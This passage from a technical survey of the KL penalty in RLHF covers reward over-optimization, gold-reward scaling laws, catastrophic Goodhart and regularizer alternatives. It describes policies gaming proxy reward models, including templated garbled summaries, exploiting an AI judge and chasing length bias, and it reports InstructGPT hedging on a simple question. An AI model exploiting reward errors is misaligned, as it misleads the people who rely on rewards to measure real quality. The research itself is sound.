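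Labelers also preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones, by 96 to 4 percent on Reddit and 84 to 16 percent on news. The researchers took this as a sign of a labeling problem, since labelers could quickly judge accuracy by checking whether a sentence appeared in the source. The model skipped greetings and other preamble when it copied, as the original GPT-2 already did.

### The bug that inverted the reward

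In one training run for positive sentiment, the model ended up writing only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues report that a code change had flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, and they describe it as "maximally bad output."

Reversing the signs of the reward and the KL penalty once each would not produce a fluent model trained toward low scores. Normal training maximizes $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Reversing each term once gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. To get low scores and keep the text fluent, training must maximize $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The bug probably reversed the penalty inside the combined reward and also reversed the combined reward as a whole. The two reversals cancel for the penalty and leave only the reward model's score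 inverted. This explanation also fits the researchers' remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, because a single flip of the combined reward turns the penalty into a bonus.

The optimum for the inverted objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(-r(x,y)/\beta)$. The first factor is still high for ordinary prose, but the second is now highest for whatever the reward model scores lowest. Labelers were told to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model trained on the inverted reward learned to produce them.

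The penalty did not prevent this content. It grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so a policy can stay within the sentiment task's usual target of 10 nats while producing only continuations that the reference generates once in about 22,000 samples. Explicit passages could easily be that common in a model trained on web text and books, whereas strings of unrelated words are probably much rarer. The penalty thus preserved GPT-2's fluency regardless of the reward's sign, but it did not separate good content from bad. The team was asleep during the run and found the problem only when training had finished.

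### Summaries at high KL

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 65,000 comparisons. They collected the comparisons in large batches instead of during training, and worked closely with the labelers to avoid the earlier mismatch in how the two groups judged quality. Training started from a supervised model. They also gave PPO's critic a separate network, because the critic's updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

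Raters preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Length explained about a third of the gap between reward-trained and supervised models at 6.7B. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

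To test how far the reward model could be trusted, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, using different values of $\beta$. Raters compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the reward model predicted the raters' preferences less well, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with them, with higher scores going to worse summaries. Later researchers measured this over-optimization more precisely with a gold reward model, as the next section describes.

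The published samples come from a policy with a divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a profane demand for change and "pls halp". Its summaries of unrelated posts followed almost the same template. With a limit of 48 tokens per summary, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was roughly 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so the policy could still find the main point even though optimization had ruined its prose.

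The 6.7B model also summarized news articles, although neither its supervised data nor its comparisons included any. Raters scored these summaries almost as highly as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries, so the reward had strengthened a more general skill than summarizing Reddit posts. The supervised model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality. When labelers compared two summaries from the reward-trained model, they chose the one the supervised model rated more probable no more than half the time, but agreed with the reward model 62 percent of the time. The comparisons used to train the reward model had therefore added information about quality that the supervised model's probabilities did not contain.

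### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT applied the recipe to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the original 175B GPT-3. When both models had 175B parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a prompt with well-chosen examples, so a prompt alone could bring out part of the improvement. Training on demonstrations worked better than prompting, and reward training worked better still.

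A model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters surely did not store more knowledge than GPT-3. The difference was in how the models applied their knowledge. When a user asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts, while the 175B InstructGPT wrote the story. Over 96 percent of the fine-tuning data was in English, so the ability to write French must have come from pretraining. The difference in compute also suggests that the model's abilities came mostly from pretraining. Training the 175B InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

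InstructGPT also picked up a habit of hedging during reward training. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. The model could also still produce toxic text. When asked for respectful text, the 175B InstructGPT averaged 0.20 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. When asked for biased and offensive text, it averaged 0.40, compared with GPT-3's 0.29. Labelers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model had become better at following both kinds of instruction.

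Reward training also made the model worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, meaning a cost in ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. They reduced it by continuing some pretraining during reinforcement learning. Their modified objective, PPO-ptx, adds the log probability of ordinary pretraining text:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

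Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's training data, $\beta$ was 0.02 and $\gamma$ was 27.8. Each update combined the two gradients, with eight pretraining passages for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time. These are the scores of the 175B models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
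| SQuAD 2.0, questions on a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed labelers' preferences. It worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the mixed version 15.2. A separate model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so much of the decline probably came from imitation and not from the reward.

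A stronger KL penalty did not fix the benchmark losses. In tests on the 1.3B model, the team raised $\beta$ a hundredfold, to 2.0, and measured divergence from the pretrained GPT-3 instead of the SFT model. The losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty probably failed because it compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, which were customer requests. It doesn't directly restrain what the policy does with a reading-comprehension passage or a sentence to translate. Pretraining text covers far more of what the original model could do, but training on it didn't fully prevent the losses either. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuAD scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

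### The KL penalty in current practice

Developers have since simplified the recipe. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes pretraining gradients and similar additions as mostly temporary supports that developers add to stabilize one setup and remove in the next generation of models. The adaptive controller has largely disappeared too. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, included one until its developers removed it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, the code behind the Olmo models, uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 by default.

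Where the penalty remains, developers estimate it from the policy's own samples. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, gives the usual procedure. The policy generates a response, both models compute the log probability of each token in it, and the sum of the differences is the estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators*, from December 2025, calls this estimator K1 and compares it with a common alternative, K3. With $\rho_t$ as the reference model's probability for token $t$ divided by the policy's, they are

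$$\mathrm{K1}_t = -\log \rho_t, \qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = \rho_t - 1 - \log \rho_t$$

In an example with only two possible tokens, the policy gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The true divergence is 0.192 nats. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.56 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.190. Both average 0.192 over the policy's samples, but K3 is close to that value on every sample. Many developers prefer K3 because of this lower variance.

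An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. The estimate can be subtracted from the reward as a plain number, or added to the loss and differentiated. The second option omits the effect of the weights on which tokens the policy samples. For K1, this removes the penalty. Raising the first token's probability by a small amount $\delta$ raises its log probability by $\delta/0.6$ and lowers the other token's by $\delta/0.4$. These changes cancel when weighted by how often each token appears, so the gradient averages to zero and the term adds only noise to the updates.

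*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward led to instability or collapse. GRPO uses K3 in the loss, which is stable but biased, and its gradient matches that of the forward KL at each token. K1 in the reward is unbiased and gave the best models. At $\beta = 0.05$, it gave Qwen a relative accuracy gain over K3 in the loss of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 percent.

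All three early OpenAI systems subtracted the log-probability difference from the reward, which is the version that did best in the comparison. But the comparison used verifiable rewards, so it doesn't show how much the choice of estimator matters for over-optimization of a learned reward model.

Developers set $\beta$ to zero because verifiable rewards carry a lower risk of over-optimization and because the penalty can slow learning. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. His group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group chose $\beta = 0$.

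Training agents has also changed which kind of drift causes trouble. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the software that generates its text can use older weights, or compute slightly different probabilities, than the software that updates the model. TMax's developers saw instability increase beyond 10 turns and none below 5. Lambert concludes that the main danger in such runs is a gap between the policy being updated and the one that produced the samples, not distance from the starting model. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens on which those two policies differ too much. A KL penalty can also help. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training on outdated samples was unstable without a penalty, and both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss steadied it. TMax's developers also found that a penalty improved stability, but they judged that it lowered reward too much.

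Without the penalty, the policy doesn't necessarily drift without limit. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B with $\beta = 0$ in which the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept climbing over about a million episodes. Training on a policy's own samples tends to favor solutions near the starting model, for reasons covered in the section on which abilities change.

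A learned reward model gives more reason to keep the penalty. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$ for InstructGPT, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02, even when training included pretraining text.

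## Over-optimization measured against a gold reward model

In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues needed human raters to find out where further optimization began to do harm. Human labels were too expensive to measure this effect in detail, especially for many reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose score they defined as the gold reward. This let them measure gold reward at every stage of optimization.

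### A reward model in place of people

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, with either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. The starting policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged zero.

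One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55, so its gold score was slightly higher than the correct answer's. The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment and has errors of its own, and the experiment measures only the gap between the two models.

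Scores on single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. As optimization continues, the average proxy score keeps climbing, while the average gold score rises, levels off and then falls. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy also earns high proxy scores on new prompts, so scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

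### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured from the starting policy. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ by method and proxy, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, so it declines more gently. The reinforcement-learning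 formula can't be right very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy score and let $u$ be the fraction that score below the chosen one. A single sample has $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $N$ has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence between these distributions is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

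$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ this gives $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats, and for $N = 60{,}000$ it gives 10.0. Sixty times as many samples move the policy only about 4 nats further. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the formula is an upper bound, tight only under some assumptions. For example, if a model always gives the same response, the best of 1,000 samples is that response and the true divergence is zero.

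Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing data up to $N = 1{,}000$. The curve still fit when they extended the experiment to $N = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the reinforcement-learning curve by fitting it to methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithm is needed.

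Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same point on its reward curve, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the plots. Best-of-N only selects among the reference policy's own samples. Each reinforcement-learning step starts from the previous step's policy, and some of the resulting changes affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-N but little for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

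### Why gold reward falls

The simplest account of over-optimization is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the gold reward and the proxy's noise have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the gold reward. The gold gain is smaller than the proxy gain but never becomes a loss, so this kind of noise can't explain a falling gold reward.

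Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving outside the region where the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length itself, and a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually make them longer than is helpful. On this reading, the noise reduces $\alpha$ and the failures outside the training region produce $\beta$. The experiment didn't separate the two causes directly, so this is an interpretation of the fitted constants.

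The same reading explains why developers collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on the latest policy's responses, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to $d$.

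### Reward models, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold reward, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all the proxies, while $\beta$ decreased roughly logarithmically with parameter count. With a larger proxy, the gold reward therefore rose at about the same rate per unit of distance at first, but peaked later and higher.

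More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the constants depend on the amount of data.

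The policy's size had little effect on over-optimization, although a more capable policy might have been expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation, in which the larger model is a better prior and both get the same evidence from the reward model. They tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the finding may not extend to current systems.

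The standard recipe includes a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without one. When they added it, the policy earned a higher proxy reward at any given KL, but its gold reward didn't measurably improve. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. They warn that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters. It is compatible with the InstructGPT finding that human ratings peaked at an intermediate penalty, because a penalty can help by ending the run near the KL where gold reward peaks, even if it doesn't raise the gold reward at any given KL.

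### How far the comparisons can carry a policy

If the penalty mainly sets the stopping point, developers need to know where that point should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from the number of comparisons. Their September 2026 paper models alignment as choosing from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes any given response admissible with probability $p$. The reference policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so it averages $\mu$. A trained policy may use $M$ comparisons in any way, as long as its average divergence from the reference is at most $K$ nats. Its expected gain over the reference then satisfies

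$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The factor $\sigma$ measures how much response quality varies. If all responses were equally good, choosing among them would gain nothing. The factor $p$ measures how much prompts have in common. When $p$ is large, a comparison made for one prompt is often informative about another. Nobody can measure $p$ directly for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues call it stylized.

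The $\sqrt{K}$ part follows from the earlier result that mean reward minus $\beta$ times KL never exceeds $\beta \log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. Let $r$ be the gold reward minus $\mu$. The reference chooses without regard to reward, so $r$ is normal with mean zero, and a normal variable has $Z = e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. Therefore, for every positive $\beta$,

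$$\Delta \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right side is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other part of the bound comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

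Suppose that $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$. Then $2pM = 6{,}000$ and $\log 6{,}001 \approx 8.7$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{17.4} \approx 4.2\sigma$, however far the policy moves. These are the limits for other budgets and datasets, in units of $\sigma$:

| KL budget | 30,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons | 3,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 nats | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
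| 20 nats | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Adding comparison data doesn't raise the limit at a divergence of 2 nats, and at 20 nats, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about an eighth. Increasing the divergence beyond 20 nats doesn't raise it.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that achieve a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. For very large datasets, the two results differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. At the sizes in the example they differ more, with leading terms of about 2.0 and 4.2, so the law describes the shape of the curve better than its height.

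### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model. A small Qwen3 model wrote responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each trained proxy, they searched for the value of $N$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-$N$ gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts.

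The peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 percent depending on the proxy's size. For the smallest proxy, $R^2$ was 99.2 percent, compared with 80 percent using $\sqrt{M}$ and 57 percent using $M$. Reweighting samples by the exponential of their score instead of using best-of-N hardly changed the results. With noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, $R^2$ was still about 95 to 96 percent.

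These figures show that returns to data are logarithmic or slower, but they are weak evidence for the square root. Plain $\log M$ fit the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0 percent), and slightly better with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly linear in $\log M$. With noiseless labels, the square root fit the two larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin. The gold scores weren't exactly normal, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend strictly on normality.

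The experiment is also narrower in scope than the formula. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, which made the data more varied as well as larger. They did not use human labels or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

They advise letting the KL budget grow as $\log(pM)$. Doubling the data would then justify only 0.69 nats of extra movement, and ten times the data would justify 2.3 nats. Because $p$ can't exceed 1, the formula also gives a limit that doesn't require estimating $p$. With the 65,000 comparisons of the summarization project, $\log(1 + 2M)$ is 11.8. Under this model, a policy 250 nats from its reference, like the one that wrote the garbled summary about the fridge, could gain no more than the maximum possible at 11.8 nats.

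A developer can't just stop reinforcement learning at 11.8 nats, however, because the law gives the smallest divergence that a given gain requires, and much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't raise the reward. Exceeding the budget doesn't by itself cause harm in the model either. The bound flattens but never falls, and optimizing a proxy that gave the correct expected reward given the comparisons would not lead to a loss. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured also requires a trained reward model that gives confident scores to responses about which its data provide little information. The budget therefore marks where gains should run out, while the size of the later losses depends on the reward model's errors. New comparisons of the policy's own responses could move the limit, since the law assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance.

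### Heavy-tailed errors

The proof of the $\sqrt{K}$ bound requires $Z$ to be finite. The same argument limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain within a KL budget, as long as extreme proxy rewards are rare enough under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential in $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the proxy reward has such a tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

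The construction gives very high-scoring responses slightly more probability. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy exceeds 1,000 with probability 1 percent but otherwise behaves like the reference. The new policy's mean reward is higher by at least 10 points, and its divergence from the reference is about $0.01 \times \log(0.01/10^{-9})$, or 0.16 nats, less a small correction. If the new policy instead exceeds 100,000 with probability one in 10,000, its mean reward is again higher by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0025 nats. If the reference policy's tail fell as $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

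If these extreme scores come from the reward model's errors, the policy is almost as good as the reference but no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A small KL divergence would then not be evidence that the reward was genuine, and no choice of penalty coefficient would rule out the bad policies. The result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples would first have to generate one of the extreme responses, and in the second example the reference produces one once in $10^{15}$ samples.

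Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true utility grow without bound.

To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for Starling. They then searched for token strings with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best string they found 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama but would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03 points, far from the large gains at small divergence that the theorem requires. A stronger search might find strings with more extreme scores, and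 light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Strictly, the tails can't be heavy, because a model with a limited context has only finitely many possible responses, so the practical question is how large the rare scores are.

The independence condition looks much less secure. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which couldn't happen if the reassuring theorem applied, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on those in the middle, whose true quality lies between −1 and 1. These errors average zero and have light tails, but the highest proxy scores still come almost entirely from the middle group, so the policy's true quality stays below 1 however hard it is optimized. The usual danger in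 RLHF therefore seems to be that errors depend on quality. Heavy tails are a further risk, though current evidence doesn't show them in practice.

For cases where they do occur, the reward can have a cap, but capping can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead replace KL with Rényi divergence:

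$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare response. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalties for the two policies in the example above are about 11.5 and 16.1 nats, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this penalty kept proxy and gold reward closer together than KL did. They built the heavy tails into the reward or induced them with adversarial tokens, so the experiments tested whether the penalty helps when tails are heavy, but not how often it is needed in practice.

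### An entropy bonus in place of the reference

Since the KL penalty often acts like early stopping, a simpler regularizer might do the same work without a reference model. One candidate is an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for keeping its choices varied. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the usual penalty with

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

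The bonus is divided by length to keep the policy from increasing it by writing more. Without that division, the optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with no factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as if every string had been equally likely at the start. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the overrated response C would reach 84 percent, compared with 12 percent under the KL objective, because its low initial probability no longer reduces its share.

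Çağatan and Akgün compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on Reddit summarization, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, every entropy-bonus run they tried soon over-optimized. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus, but the 1-billion model did as well without it, so the stability came from the lower learning rate rather than the bonus. The 2.8-billion model over-optimized even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat its supervised starting point. A much tighter PPO clipping range didn't help.

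The KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back. The entropy bonus grows whenever the policy samples text to which it assigns low probability, including nonsense produced by drift, so it can reward further drift. In the failed runs, the bonus tended to rise as over-optimization began. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at the higher learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still didn't improve reliably. They ran each setting once, on one task, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may partly be chance. The failures at the higher learning rate are harder to attribute to chance because they occurred at every model size tested.

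Even when an entropy bonus fails, training can sometimes work without a reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient. The idea is that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, and that keeping the gradient small keeps the policy in flatter regions. In one run with an AI judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true reward collapsed. The new penalty prevented this, and in RLHF tests it gave higher win rates than a KL penalty. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't cover reward-model errors that extend over a broad, flat region, which might include a bias toward longer answers.

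## Why the same reward model trains one policy well and another badly

Over-optimization begins when a policy follows a reward model's errors too far. A reward model can also fail when its scores are correct but so close together on the policy's responses that training barely changes the policy. The spread of these scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one starting policy can work badly for another.

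### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a second property matters just as much for training. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a given policy is likely to produce:

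$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently from the policy. It therefore depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy gives each response, whereas accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

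Suppose a policy gives a poor response with probability 0.80, a mediocre one with probability 0.19 and the best one with probability 0.01. If a reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, the variance of the reward is about 0.046. Scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 rank the responses in the same order, but the variance is only about 0.00002.

Low variance slows training because each response affects the policy gradient in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero, and the unlikely responses have too little probability to add much to the gradient. In the example, the second set of scores makes every advantage 50 times smaller. In the extreme case, Fan's test, 99 percent of the sample groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal.

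Multiplying the scores by 50 would restore the variance, but it would also magnify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that such scaling didn't change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad responses, but they consider how best to raise variance an open question. Another option is to select training prompts by their reward variance. *MMR1* (2025), on reasoning about images and text, does this based on a proof that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient update is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance.

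### Three theorems about training speed

Razin and colleagues prove three results about how long training takes to raise the average reward by a chosen amount. They assume exact gradients and an extremely small learning rate, so "time" means the total amount of training rather than the number of steps.

The first theorem gives a minimum time that grows as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty, and to any model that generates text token by token. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly. However, the bound also depends on how sensitive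 the network's outputs are to its weights, and that sensitivity could in principle increase during training and offset the low variance.

The other two theorems assume a simpler, tabular policy, in which every response to every prompt has its own adjustable logit. A logit is the number a model assigns to an option before converting these numbers into probabilities. For these policies, the minimum time grows faster, as the inverse square root of the variance.

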